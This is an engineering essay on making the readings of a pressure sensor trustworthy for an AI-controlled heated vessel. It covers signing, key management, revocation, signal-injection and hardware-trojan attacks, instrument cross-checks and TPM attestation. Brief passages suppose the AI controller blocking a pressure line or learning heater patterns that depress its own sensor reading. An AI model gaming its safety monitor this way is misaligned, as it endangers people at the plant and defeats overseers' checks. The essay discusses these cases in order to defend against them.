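The vessel's builder can put the signing key in one of three places. The cheapest is a gateway, a computer that collects data from many sensors and signs for all of them. It needs only one key and is easy to update. But on this vessel the operator, the party most likely to alter readings, runs the gateway and could use a program on it to change a reading just before signing. The signature would then protect the reading only from other parties.

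Signing at the converter reveals changes made to a reading in the plant's network or computers, but not changes made to the signal in the cable between the transducer and the converter. Suppose the transducer sends a current of 4 milliamps at zero pressure, plus 1 milliamp for each bar. At 10.4 bar, it sends 14.4 milliamps. If someone wires a resistor across the converter's input that diverts 1.7 milliamps, the converter measures 12.7 milliamps and puts a valid signature on a reading of 8.7 bar.

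In *Fingerprinting Analog IoT Sensors for Secret-Free Authentication*, Lorenz, Thamsen and colleagues (2020) call this the problem of sensor-crypto separation and try to solve it by recognising the sensor at the far end of the wire. Small manufacturing differences make each sensor's circuit respond a little differently to alternating current. Before installation, the researchers apply 1,000 frequencies, from 1 kHz to 1 MHz, and store the sensor's output voltage at each. Later, the device tests a few of those frequencies, chosen by hashing the current time, and a remote party compares the responses with the stored ones.

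They tried this on four models of temperature sensor, using laboratory instruments. For two of the models, the results were:

| Model | Rejected the genuine sensor | Accepted another unit of the same model | Accepted a different model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TMP36 | 6.5% | 1.7% | 0% |
| MCP9700 | 2.2% | 29.9% | 0% |

The method works well for detecting that a sensor has been replaced with a different kind. It is much less reliable when the replacement is an identical sensor from the same production line. Testing once a minute would give the vessel's certifier between 32 and 94 false alarms a day. The responses also vary with temperature, which Lorenz and colleagues held to within about half a degree, and the temperature of a heated vessel won't stay that steady.

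A more basic weakness is that the test identifies the sensor but doesn't verify the signal. An attacker's device on the wire could pass the test frequencies through to the real P1 and alter only the pressure signal between tests. Because the clock determines the frequencies and the test times, the attacker could set the device to stop interfering during each test.

Other researchers have proposed building the sensor and an identifying circuit as one part, so that each measurement is authenticated before it leaves the part. Lorenz and colleagues cite such designs for light, pressure, voltage and capacitance. These designs need special circuits, so they don't help with sensors already on the market.

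The remaining choice is to put an ordinary signing chip in the same sealed housing as the transducer and converter. This isn't always possible. *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, Crawford and Chadwick's case study of a worldwide monitoring network whose member states distrust each other, reports that some underground and underwater detectors had no practical place for a signing device at the exact point of measurement. The housing on a pressure vessel also gets hot, and replacing it may mean shutting the plant down. Still, the housing seems the best place for P1. It reduces the exposed wire from metres of cable to a few centimetres inside a case, and P1 can include the state of a switch on the case in every signed message. P1 will still sign whatever its transducer produces, including readings caused by false physical input.

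### Enrolling and replacing a sensor

Before the certifier can check any signature, it needs to know which public key belongs to P1. Crawford and Chadwick describe a procedure that never relies on one person:

1. A team at the station generates the key pair there.
2. The observers send the public key to a key centre in messages that they sign themselves.
3. At the centre, several officials check those signatures. At least m of the n officials must approve.
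4. The certification authority then issues a certificate for the station.

Normally the device would also sign its own certificate request to show that it has the matching private key. Some of the network's detectors were too limited to do this, so the observers had to vouch that those detectors had the keys.

For the vessel, P1 should generate its key on site in front of the operator and the certifier, and the chip should have no command for reading the key out. This prevents a contractor from loading the key at the factory and keeping a copy, but someone could still extract it from the chip by physical attack.

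A device with a correctly enrolled key can still sign false readings. *Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk, 2015) treats confidence in the equipment and confidence in the data as two related tasks. *Defining the Questions* (Hauck, MacArthur and colleagues) describes random selection, one method for checking equipment that the inspector can't take apart. The host presents several supposedly identical copies, and the inspector picks one to install and another to dismantle.

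Suppose the operator offers ten sensors and has doctored five of them. The chance that the certifier installs a doctored one and dismantles a sound one is 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28 percent, and no other number of doctored sensors gives the operator better odds. If the certifier dismantles three, the operator does best by doctoring two, and the chance falls to about 13 percent. Hauck and colleagues warn that someone may swap the chosen part afterwards, because people often miss changes when distracted. They advise putting each part into a tamper-indicating container as soon as the inspector has chosen it, and treating a fire alarm or a birthday cake as a possible diversion.

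Replacing a key is simpler if the old one is still good. In a preliminary protocol from Crawford and Chadwick, the old key countersigns the request for the new one. But a thief who has the old key could countersign a key of his own, so the station must also receive a signed command from several authorised people before it generates a new pair. If P1 has failed altogether, the team has no old key to use and must enrol the new sensor from the beginning.

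If P1's key stays valid after the sensor is removed, the operator can keep P1 on a workbench at a steady 8.7 bar and collect genuine signatures from it. The log should therefore record P1's last counter value, and the certifier should revoke the key the same day by publishing a signed notice that it is no longer valid.

### Nikon's signing cameras

Cameras that sign images at the sensor have recently gone on general sale. In August 2025 Nikon added signing to its Z6III camera, following C2PA, an industry standard for recording an image's origin and edits. Within days the photographer Adam Horshack found a way around it. When combining several exposures into one picture, the camera would accept an image from another camera as one of the exposures and sign the result. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Horshack later got a valid signature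 on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner.

The camera signed data that hadn't come from its own lens, so Horshack didn't have to break the signature scheme or steal a key. A pressure sensor may have a similar weakness. Many industrial sensors can output a made-up value so that technicians can test the wiring. If the signing chip comes after that function, it will sign whatever value is entered, such as 8.7 bar. P1 should either lack this function or mark every such value as a test in the signed message.

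Nikon suspended the service and then withdrew every certificate it had issued, including those for genuine photographs as well as the pug image. It told users in an email, reproduced by PetaPixel, that the credentials on existing images were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". According to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026), the service was still off a year later.

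Revocation also didn't take effect everywhere. Cameras that had not connected to Nikon's service since the suspension could still sign images. The available checking tools did not check for revoked certificates by default, so they still accepted the false images. Crawford and Chadwick describe the same delay for commands sent to a station, where a station that hasn't yet received a revocation may carry out a command from someone who no longer has the authority to give it. The certifier's software should fetch the current revocation list before each check, and return no result if it can't.

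### Old readings after a key is stolen

A thief who has P1's key can write any date inside a signed reading, so that date is worthless as evidence, but the date of a witnessed checkpoint is still reliable. Suppose an inspector opened P1 on 10 May and found everything in order, and in September the certifier learns that someone has the key. The certifier can keep relying on signatures that a checkpoint covered by 10 May, regardless of when the theft was discovered. Signatures that first appear under a later checkpoint no longer establish origin, even if they are dated April.

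If the contractor copied the key at the factory, or a flaw was present from the start, as in Nikon's case, there is no safe date. The log still shows which readings the operator submitted and when, so it can expose a later change in the operator's account. To use the readings as evidence about the gas, the certifier would need a second record, such as the gauge with a maximum pointer.

Timestamps also help in less extreme cases. The signing system that Canon began offering to news organisations in May 2026 includes trusted timestamps (Canon, 2026).

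### A sensor that serves for twenty years

P1 may stay on the vessel until the late 2040s, and its signature scheme may not last that long. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about the discoveries behind that month's US warning. Researchers at each company had independently found flaws in the mathematics of cryptography that internet users rely on today. The flaws do not affect the post-quantum standards, the US schemes meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to new schemes in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

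Neither the companies nor the government named the affected schemes. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wants organisations to look for a list of schemes that includes P-256, a mathematical curve used in many signatures. One cryptographer infers that curves of this size are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, while the security firm Bitsight reads the list only as a checklist. Many small signing chips support only P-256, and sealing one into a new sensor now would be unwise whichever reading is right.

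The obvious replacement is ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature standard based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). In November Anthropic raised concern about ML-DSA by releasing a quantum algorithm, found by its AI model Claude, for certain lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, concludes that against ML-DSA the algorithm needs vastly more computation than older attacks that were already far from feasible. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version. NIST (2026), the agency that sets the standards, remains confident in them.

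CIRG expects the attack to improve. It recommends using the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and designing systems so that each scheme is easy to replace. P1 could sign with both ML-DSA and an older scheme on a larger curve, so that a forger would have to break both.

The main drawback of signing is the size of the signatures. At the highest security level, an ML-DSA signature takes 4,627 bytes, so signing every reading would add 146 GB a year. P1 can instead build a small Merkle tree over each minute's 60 readings and sign only the top hash, which takes 2.4 GB a year. The controller can't wait a minute for a signature, so P1 should also attach a short tag to each reading, using a key it shares with the controller. Google is supporting a similar approach for websites with Merkle Tree Certificates, in which one signature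 covers many certificates.

Replacing a signature scheme in a sealed sensor means changing its software, and anyone who can do that can make P1 sign anything. Both the operator and the certifier should therefore have to approve each update. If P1 checks their approvals with the scheme that has just failed, an attacker can forge them. SLH-DSA is a better choice for this check because its security depends only on hash functions. Its signatures are large and slow to make, but a sensor will receive few updates.

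Old readings also need protection. Suppose P1 signed its 2026 readings with P-256, and by 2040 anyone can forge such signatures. A forger could then produce a validly signed reading of 10.6 or 8.7 bar for any second of 2026. To guard against this, the builder has the witnesses sign the log's top hash again in 2027 with a new scheme. That hash must cover the signatures, certificates and revocation lists as well as the readings. A forger in 2040 could still sign a false reading, but couldn't produce an inclusion proof linking it to the 2027 hash.

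Re-timestamping shows that a signature existed in 2027, but not that it was genuine, because someone may have found a weakness that was always there before then. Older checkpoints are therefore more valuable than new ones. If a witness kept its own copy of the log's top hash from January 2026, that copy is evidence even without a signature, as long as the certifier trusts the witness and SHA-256 is still secure.

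If SHA-256 begins to weaken, signing the old top hash again is not enough, because someone might later find a different reading that produces the same hash. The builder has to hash all the original data with a new function while SHA-256 is still secure. The computation is easy for twenty years of readings, about 631 million, but somebody must have kept the readings and not just the hashes.

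## Deceiving the sensor before the reading is signed

Suppose P1 has every protection described so far. Its transducer, converter and signing chip share one sealed housing, nobody else has the key, and witnesses sign a checkpoint of the log every minute. The relief valve has stuck shut, the gas has reached 11 bar, and interference near the housing makes P1 measure 9.0 bar. P1 signs that value, the logger stores it, and the witnesses sign the next checkpoint, all as designed. The controller keeps the heater on because the recorded pressure is within the limit.

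### Two states of the vessel, one signal

If the gas is at 9 bar and nothing interferes, P1's transducer sends the converter 13 milliamps. At 11 bar, the converter should receive 15 milliamps, but if interference removes 2, it receives 13, the same as at 9 bar.

P1 computes everything else from that current, its clock and its key. These are the same in both cases, so the number, signature, hashes and checkpoints match too. (Some schemes use random numbers when signing, but then each possible signature is equally likely in both cases.) As with the vent opening that the operator left out of the log, no sound rule based only on these records can establish that the gas is below 10 bar, although this time nobody has left anything out. A second signing chip would only add another valid signature to the same wrong value.

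Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019) conclude in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* that the conversion of a physical quantity into an electrical one "fundamentally cannot be authenticated". Gas pressure, for example, carries no cryptographic signature that a sensor could check.

The argument applies only if the two currents match in every detail, including their noise and their response to a test. It also applies only to rules that use P1 alone. So besides keeping interference out, a builder can look for traces of it in the signal or compare P1 with another instrument.

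### Changing the spot that the sensor measures

Some attacks deceive a sensor that is working correctly. *SoK* (2020), a survey by Yan, Shin and colleagues, describes someone aiming a hairdryer at a thermocouple, a small temperature probe. The probe correctly measures the heated air around it, but the reading is too high for the room. The survey also describes milk adulterated with melamine, a nitrogen-rich compound that lets the milk pass a test that uses nitrogen to estimate protein.

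The easiest way to deceive a sensor on the vessel is to block its pressure line. The controller that closed the cleaning valve exploited this, which broke separation. But if dirt seals the pipe at 9 bar while the vessel climbs to 11, all eight record assumptions can still hold, and the world model is wrong because it includes the assumption that the pipe is open. Someone could also cool the pocket in the vessel wall that holds the thermometer, or dilute the sample that reaches a gas analyser.

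Yan and colleagues leave such attacks out of their survey because a better sensor would not stop them. The usual remedy is to measure something else as well, such as the protein itself. The vessel's builder can also give P1 its own wide opening into the vessel, with no valve, and have the certifier inspect that opening.

### How interference turns into a pressure reading

The other route is signal injection, which exploits the physics of the sensor. P1's signal passes from the transducer through an amplifier and a filter to the converter, and none of these parts checks its input. Yan and colleagues call this a "chain of blind trust".

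Interference enters a sensor through parts that respond to something other than the quantity being measured. A wire picks up radio waves like an antenna, especially when its length is close to a quarter of the wavelength. The thin diaphragm in a pressure sensor vibrates strongly in response to sound at its natural frequency. Light can generate a current in a chip, or heat a membrane until it moves.

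These waves usually alternate thousands or millions of times a second around an average of zero, while gas pressure changes slowly. One would expect them to average out, but ordinary components can turn them into a steady shift:

- **A curved response.** Suppose that for an input v the amplifier's output is v + av², where a is small. A wave of amplitude V averages zero, but its square averages V²/2, so the output shifts by aV²/2 for as long as the wave lasts. If a is −0.04 per bar and the wave's amplitude is equivalent to 10 bar, the shift is −2 bar.
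- **Clipping.** An amplifier can't deliver more than its power supply allows. If it cuts off the tops of the wave but not the bottoms, the average falls.
- **Sampling.** Suppose the converter samples the current 1,000 times a second. It catches a wave of exactly 1,000 cycles a second at the same point in each cycle, and records a constant. At 1,000.1 cycles, the recorded value drifts up and down once every ten seconds, like a slow change in pressure.

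A filter that removes fast changes has to come before the component that causes the shift. If placed after it, the filter lets the shift through and may also remove the leftover fast wave that would have revealed the attack.

A sensor with all its parts on one chip and a digital output can still be deceived. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen note that sound has falsified the readings of motion sensors built this way. P1's sealed housing shortens the exposed wire, but P1 still has an amplifier and a diaphragm.

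### Sensors that attackers steered or only disturbed

The danger depends heavily on whether an attacker can choose the false value. If interference makes P1 jump between 3 and 14 bar, the monitor rejects readings above 9.1 bar and the plant shuts down. The operator loses production, but the vessel is probably safe. A steady false reading of 9.0 bar is far more dangerous because it stays below the monitor's limit.

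*SoK* (Jiang, Long and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 80 studies of electromagnetic interference and sorts the attacks by this distinction. The table adds attacks that use sound or light from the other surveys.

| Target | Interference | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microphone | Ultrasound, laser or radio waves | Steered: accepted spoken commands that nobody spoke |
| Accelerometer in a phone | Sound | Steered: the phone lay still but drove a toy car |
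| Gyroscope | Sound | Disturbed at first, steered in later work |
| Inverter in a power grid | Magnetic or radio | Steered |
| Thermometer in an infant incubator | Radio waves | Disturbed |
| Industrial valve | Through its wiring | Disturbed |

Pressure sensors are also vulnerable. Barua and Al Faruque (2022), in *Sensor Security*, report that sound at the right frequency falsified the readings of sensors that monitor a negative pressure room, where the pressure has to stay lower than outside so that air doesn't leak out. In another experiment, radio interference falsified the pressure reading in an inflation pump and affected how the pump ran.

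The distance from which an attacker can deceive a sensor varies widely. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that lasers have worked on microphones from 25 metres and ultrasound from about 20. Sound has reached motion sensors and other non-acoustic sensors from at most 7.7 metres. A laser attack on pressure sensors needed more than $10,000 of equipment in a fixed position. Most radio attacks worked only within about 10 centimetres, although Jiang and colleagues found a few that worked from more than 6 metres. Interference sent along a cable can travel more than 10 metres. Low power is sometimes enough, as in an early attack on microphones and heart devices that used less than 10 watts.

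Jiang and colleagues found little evidence for the suggestion, made in many papers, that a stronger amplifier or a better antenna would extend an attack's range. They also found that almost all attacks that set a sensor to a chosen value rely on the assumption that the attacker can watch the sensor's output while adjusting the interference. The effect depends so much on distance and angle that most of these attacks work only on targets that don't move.

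These limits hinder a stranger outside the fence but do little to restrain the operator. P1 is bolted in place, its readings appear on the operator's screen, and a device hidden in the cabinet could be a few centimetres from the cable. The certifier should therefore assume that the operator could steer P1's readings, even if nobody has yet shown this for P1's model.

The controller may also be able to interfere. Xiao and colleagues raise the possibility of attacks that use a machine's own components, such as motors or speakers, against its sensors. The vessel's heater switches large currents close to P1. If a certain switching pattern lowered P1's reading, training that penalises high readings could favour that pattern. In the world model, the heater affects P1 only through the gas, so this would be a failure of separation. The certifier can test for it by holding the vessel at a known pressure,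 running the heater through its full range of patterns, and watching P1.

### Malicious circuits built into the sensor

An attacker who can reach P1 before installation can add a weakness instead of searching for one. In *SenTrojan*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added weaknesses to 14 commercial sensors for pressure, temperature, light, sound, tilt and human presence. Each modified sensor worked normally until it received a particular sound, light or radio signal, with no software or digital command involved.

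One design adds a small circuit that detects the trigger and switches the output to a preset value. For a pressure sensor on a brake pedal, this took three small chips, twelve other components and a microphone to pick up ultrasound. The trigger forced the reading to zero in 48 of 50 trials. In a simulation that used the real sensor's output, the car failed to brake and hit an obstacle. Someone building such a circuit for P1 would presumably choose 8.7 bar as the preset value.

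The other design alters the sensor so little that the change could pass for a manufacturing defect. On one temperature sensor, Wang and colleagues only lengthened the wires from 1 to 10 centimetres. Radio waves could shift the original sensor's reading by −2.2 to +5.6°C, and the modified sensor's by −11.6 to +27.1°C.

Routine checks would probably miss both designs. Without the trigger, the modified sensors' readings stayed within 3 percent of normal on average, and the pressure sensor's within 1 percent. Some versions respond only to a trigger that lasts about four seconds, so a brief factory test wouldn't set them off. Comparing a sensor's electrical impedance with a trusted copy's may reveal an added circuit, but probably not a longer wire.

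Wang and colleagues built most of their circuits on separate boards, so the tests show that the circuits work but don't show whether they would stay hidden. For one microphone, they fitted the malicious part into about 6 by 2 millimetres, which would be easy to hide in P1's housing.

This weakens the practice of randomly choosing one sensor to install and another to dismantle, which works only if the inspector can recognise a doctored one. The certifier could help by buying P1 from ordinary stock without saying what it was for, and by comparing the dismantled copy with the manufacturer's drawings, including the wire lengths.

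### Shields, filters and a dummy transducer

Jiang and colleagues consider shielding the sensor with a metal housing a weak defence, because an attacker can respond with more power. A shield that reduces interference by 40 decibels cuts its power by a factor of 10,000, so the attacker needs 10,000 times as much power to compensate.

For the vessel, this seems too pessimistic. An attack that needs 10 watts without the shield would need 100 kilowatts with it, and nobody could bring a transmitter that powerful into a plant unnoticed. Moving closer would be easier. The strength of a radio wave falls roughly with the square of the distance, so an attacker who could succeed from 6 metres without the shield would have to be within 6 centimetres with it. That largely rules out a stranger with an antenna, but not someone who can open the cabinet.

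Shields are less useful against strong magnets and sound. Barua and Al Faruque point out that a stronger magnet can overcome any given thickness of shielding. Sound is a small, fast change in pressure, and P1's diaphragm has to touch the gas, so sound that reaches the gas can reach the diaphragm.

Optical fibre is a better choice than shielding for a long cable, because it doesn't pick up radio waves. Filters help too, but Jiang and colleagues warn that even a short stretch of wire can let interference past an expensive filter. Standard tests for electromagnetic interference cover only certain frequencies, and Xiao and colleagues note that data sheets don't list a sensor's response to signals outside its intended range. The builder therefore can't look up how well P1 would resist interference.

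A dummy transducer can detect some of the interference that gets through. It's a copy of the real one that responds to the same interference but not to the gas. For P1, it could be a second transducer of the same model, sealed at 1 bar inside the same housing. If it suddenly reads −1 bar, something other than the gas is affecting the electronics. P1 should sign both values so the certifier can check the dummy's history later.

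In the inflation pump experiment, researchers measured the interference by a related method and subtracted it from the pressure signal. Barua and Al Faruque note that the dummy and the pressure sensor are never in exactly the same place, and that subtraction fails once the interference saturates the amplifier. For a safety certificate, it's better to treat the reading as missing when the dummy is disturbed than to correct it.

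### Challenging the sensor

Sensors that emit energy, such as radar and ultrasonic rangefinders, can test the signal they receive. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) describes a scheme called PyCRA, in which the sensor switches off its transmitter at random moments. The echo should then disappear, so any signal that remains comes from another source.

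An attacker who notices that the sensor has gone silent can stop transmitting too, but no physical device stops instantly. In one example, the attacker reacts at once and the false signal takes 2 milliseconds to die away. The sensor's own signal takes about 35 milliseconds to fade, which could hide what is left of the false one. PyCRA therefore calculates how the sensor's signal should fade, subtracts that from what it receives, and raises an alarm if too much remains.

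PyCRA assumes that the attacker can't touch the sensor and that the measured object hasn't been tampered with. Barua and Al Faruque report that other researchers bypassed it with a low-cost circuit. It also doesn't work for passive sensors, and P1 is passive because it can't switch off the gas.

P1 could use a more limited version of the idea. Its transducer needs electrical power, so P1 can cut that power briefly at random moments. The current should then fall to zero, and any that remains would reveal radio interference in the wire. The test would miss sound that shakes the diaphragm, because an unpowered transducer produces no signal, whether the vibration is real or false.

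The plant can also test P1 from outside. Yan and colleagues describe systems that use an actuator to disturb a sensor's surroundings and compare its response with the expected one. Suppose a device that the AI controller can't influence opens the vent at random times, just long enough to release about 3 percent of the gas. If the pressure line is blocked, P1's reading doesn't change, which exposes the blockage.

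A constant shift is harder to detect this way. Releasing 3 percent of the gas lowers the pressure by about 0.27 bar if it started at 9 bar and by 0.33 bar if it started at 11. Telling these apart requires P1 to measure the drop to within a few hundredths of a bar. That may be possible if most of its 0.5 bar error is a constant offset, because an offset doesn't affect the difference between two readings.

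### Recognising a sensor by its noise

A sensor's noise, like its response to test frequencies, differs slightly from unit to unit. In *NoiSense*, Ahmed, Mathur and Ochoa (2017) tested whether this noise can identify sensors. They used 44 sensors, 21 of them in a water treatment plant and a water distribution network built for research. A program took one reading per second and computed eight statistics for each block of readings, typically two minutes long. It then had to pick the right sensor from others of the same model.

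The method was right between 90 and 99 percent of the time, depending on the type of sensor, and 92.5 percent of the time for eight pressure transmitters. If it failed to recognise the genuine P1 in 7.5 percent of blocks, it would raise 54 false alarms a day. The researchers also had to measure the noise of tank level sensors while the water was still, because sloshing adds noise, and the pressure in a heated vessel is rarely that steady.

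The method works well against a malicious circuit that outputs a constant 8.7 bar, because the program would detect the missing sensor noise. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that it works poorly against a replay, because a recording contains the right noise. An attacker who has learned the noise pattern can also add it to any false value. Interference that only shifts P1's reading by 2 bar may leave most of the noise unchanged, so a familiar noise pattern is weak evidence that the pressure reading is correct.

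### Making pressure, temperature and inflow agree

A second instrument of a different kind is a stronger check than one of the same kind, because the same interference is unlikely to distort both readings in the same way. Even two motion sensors of different models usually respond to different sound frequencies, as Xiao and colleagues note. But interference in a shared power line can reach every sensor connected to it, so the second instrument needs its own power supply.

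How the software combines the instruments also matters. Many systems blend their sensors into one estimate and give more weight to those that seem more certain. In one experiment on self-driving software, the motion sensor and the laser scanner were both uncertain for a while, so satellite positioning dominated the estimate and a false satellite signal could control it. The vessel's software should compare its instruments instead of averaging them, because averaging gauges that read 9 and 11 bar would give a normal-looking 10 and hide the disagreement.

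For a gas, a pressure reading can be compared directly with the pressure p calculated from p = nRT/V, where n is the amount of gas, T its absolute temperature, V its volume and R a constant. A thermometer gives T, and flow meters on the feed and the vent give n. Suppose the vessel has a volume of one cubic metre and holds 300 moles of gas. Its pressure, measured from vacuum, is 9.0 bar at 361 kelvin (88°C) and 11.0 bar at 441 kelvin (168°C).

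In the table, the true state is always 300 moles at 441 kelvin and 11.0 bar, and P1 always reads 9.0.

| Thermometer | Gas according to the flow meters | Calculated pressure | Does it agree with P1? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 441 K | 300 mol | 11.0 bar | No |
| 361 K | 300 mol | 9.0 bar | Yes |
| 441 K | 245 mol | 9.0 bar | Yes |
| 401 K | 270 mol | 9.0 bar | Yes |

Deceiving P1 alone no longer works. The attacker also has to make the thermometer read 80 degrees low, make the flow meters undercount by 55 moles, or combine smaller errors in both. Wang and colleagues lowered the reading of their modified temperature sensor by at most 11.6 degrees. Cooling the pocket around the thermometer might produce a larger shift. The comparison also detects a blocked pressure line, which the dummy transducer and the noise pattern can't.

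The instruments never agree exactly, so the software needs a tolerance, and an attacker can avoid detection by staying within it. Suppose the thermometer is accurate to within 2 degrees and the amount of gas is known to within 3 percent. Near 10 bar, the calculated pressure can then be wrong by about 0.35 bar. P1 can be wrong by 0.5 bar, so the two can differ by 0.85 bar without any tampering, and the alarm must allow for that.

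An attacker can therefore push P1 to 0.85 bar below the calculated pressure without raising an alarm. The calculated pressure may itself be 0.35 bar too low, so the total error can reach 1.2 bar. If the recorded pressure is 9.0 bar and the gas pressure can rise by 0.4 bar before the next reading, the gas could reach 10.6 bar. To keep it at or below 10 bar, the engineers would have to lower the limit on recorded pressure to 8.4 bar. The certificate would then no longer need P1 to be accurate, but it would need thermometer and flow meter readings that nobody has falsified, and a controller that stops heating as soon as the alarm sounds.

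A slow attack can still go undetected if the software uses P1 to correct its estimate of the amount of gas. Engineers may be tempted to make this correction every hour because flow meter errors add up over the day. An attacker could then lower P1's reading by a further 0.8 bar each hour, staying within the tolerance each time, and the reading would be 2.4 bar too low after three hours. The software has to reset its estimate from something independent of P1, such as the vessel's weight or a state in which the vessel is known to be empty.

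### What a provably valid sensor would prove

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro have called for sensors whose readings are provably valid. This seems partly achievable for P1. Engineers could prove that the chip signs only numbers from its own converter, that no test command can replace them, and that every number carries the correct time and counter value. Such a proof would have ruled out the flaw in Nikon's cameras.

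A proof about the analog parts is harder but may be possible. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen describe recent work that mathematically defines security against signal injection, including how closely an attacker can make the converter's input match a chosen waveform. With a good model of P1's circuit, engineers might prove, for example, that the reading is within 0.5 bar of the pressure at the port if radio waves, sound, light and temperature at the housing stay within stated limits.

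The condition about the surroundings can't be removed. With the right interference, a gas pressure of 11 bar produces the same current as a gas pressure of 9 bar, so a proof about P1 has to exclude that interference by assumption. It also has to assume that P1 was built as drawn, without a longer wire or an extra diode, and that the model includes every way energy can reach the circuit. Xiao and colleagues sort the possibilities into 49 conversions between seven forms of energy, and list several that nobody has yet tried to exploit, including most that involve heat. Even a complete proof would cover P1 only from the port inward, so it couldn't rule out a blocked pipe.

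Jiang and colleagues found no research that applies formal methods to electromagnetic interference, and few of the defences in their survey had been tested thoroughly.

Such a proof would still improve the certificate. An inspector can do little to check the claim "P1 is accurate to 0.5 bar" beyond the yearly calibration. The inspector can test "No radio field at the housing exceeds 10 volts per metre" with a field meter, and the builder can support it with a shield, a locked cabinet and a rule against transmitters nearby. The field meter is also a sensor that someone could deceive, but they would have to deceive P1 at the same time.

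## Attesting the software that handles the readings

A correct, signed reading still passes through software before the controller acts on it. A program on the vessel's logging computer checks P1's signatures, smooths out noise and stores the result, which the controller uses as the recorded pressure. Suppose someone installs a version that averages the last ten readings. If the pressure is rising by 0.4 bar per second, the ten readings might run from 7.1 to 10.7 bar and average 8.9. The controller keeps heating, although P1 correctly measured and signed 10.7 bar.

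P1's signature doesn't cover the average, because P1 didn't compute it. The software identity assumption has failed. The certifier could inspect the computer's disk, but the operator could install another version the next day. Remote attestation lets the certifier check which software the computer has loaded, from a distance and as often as it likes.

### One attestation, step by step

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the roles in an attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 9334. In one of its use cases, which is similar to the vessel's, equipment for hazardous chemical processing accepts commands only from devices that have passed attestation.

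| Role | Task | At the vessel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about itself | The logging computer |
| Verifier | Judges the evidence and issues a result | The certifier's server |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The certifier, or a switch that controls the heater |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware | The chip's manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the hashes of approved software | The software's developers |

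One party can have several roles. The certifier here is both verifier and relying party.

Suppose the logging computer contains a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with 24 registers for measurements. Software can't write a chosen value into the register used during start-up. It can only extend the register, which replaces the old value with new = H(old, measurement). The register returns to its starting value, r₀, only when the computer restarts. An attestation then goes as follows:

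1. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system. It extends the register to r₁ = H(r₀, m₁), where m₁ is that hash, and starts the bootloader.
2. The bootloader hashes the operating system's kernel, extends the register to r₂ = H(r₁, m₂), and starts the kernel.
3. The kernel hashes the logging program and its settings, extends the register to r₃ = H(r₂, m₃), and starts the program.
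4. The certifier sends a fresh random number, N.
5. The TPM signs N and r₃ with its attestation key.
6. The certifier checks that the signature leads through a chain of certificates to the manufacturer, that r₃ matches the reference value, and that N is the number it just sent.

Each stage hashes the next one before starting it, so the bootloader records a modified kernel's hash in r₂ before that kernel runs. The kernel can't conceal the modification afterwards. It could report a false m₃, but to produce the expected r₃ it would need a measurement that hashes to a value fixed in advance, and in practice nobody can find one.

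Nothing measures the read-only code in the first step, so the certifier relies on the manufacturer's assurance that it is sound. The manufacturer also certifies a permanent key in each TPM. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) explains that this key lets a verifier confirm that the attestation key belongs to a genuine TPM. The random number prevents the operator from saving a valid report and sending it again after changing the software.

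The measurements have to include settings as well as programs, because the number of readings to average may be set by a single line in a settings file. For an AI controller, they also have to include the model weights file. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes measuring the model and the scoring rubric in AI systems that help score grant applications.

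The verifier's own software is also part of the trusted base. It parses data that an attacker may have written, in a different format for each kind of hardware. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) points out that in existing verifiers a bug in the code for one format can compromise the checks for all of them, and instead runs each format's code in a sandbox. The code for the vessel's hardware still has to be correct, or the verifier could accept a bad report from that hardware.

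### What a valid report establishes

If all three checks pass, the certifier can conclude that a genuine TPM signed r₃ after the certifier sent N, and that r₃ is the value that results from loading the approved software in the approved order. This assumes that nobody else has the attestation key. Four other conclusions don't follow:

- **The software is correct.** If the approved version averages ten readings, the report is valid and the vessel still overheats.
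- **The software is unchanged since it was loaded.** The hash describes the program as it was at start-up.
- **The inputs are true.** The approved program handles a false 9.0 bar from a blocked pipe in the same way as a true one.
- **The computer is at the plant.** It could be in an office on the other side of town.

The report also doesn't link the program to any particular log entry. To add that link, the program can generate a signing key when it starts, and the report can include the matching public key. Bicakci's design goes further and produces a signed record for each grant application, combining the input's hash, the software's measurement and the output. Once a minute, the vessel's program could similarly sign the 60 readings it received and the 60 values it passed to the controller.

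For a calculation as simple as an average, the certifier can also recompute the averages from P1's signed readings and compare them with the stored ones. This is stronger evidence than attestation because it doesn't depend on the computer's hardware. But it exposes a wrong average only afterward, whereas attestation can reveal the wrong program before the heater comes on.

### TPMs, TEEs and small microcontrollers

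| Hardware | What it can attest | What else has to work | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TPM | Every stage of start-up | The start-up code and the whole kernel | Changes to programs in memory |
| TEE | One isolated program or virtual machine | The processor's isolation | The programs that call it |
| Microcontroller with a small hardware addition | The program in its memory | A short measuring routine and a protected key | Changes between measurements |

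A TPM relies on other components to take measurements and send it the values, as Birkholz and colleagues note. The trusted base therefore includes the kernel and anyone with full privileges on the computer. An operator who runs the approved kernel may be able to alter the logging program in memory without changing r₃.

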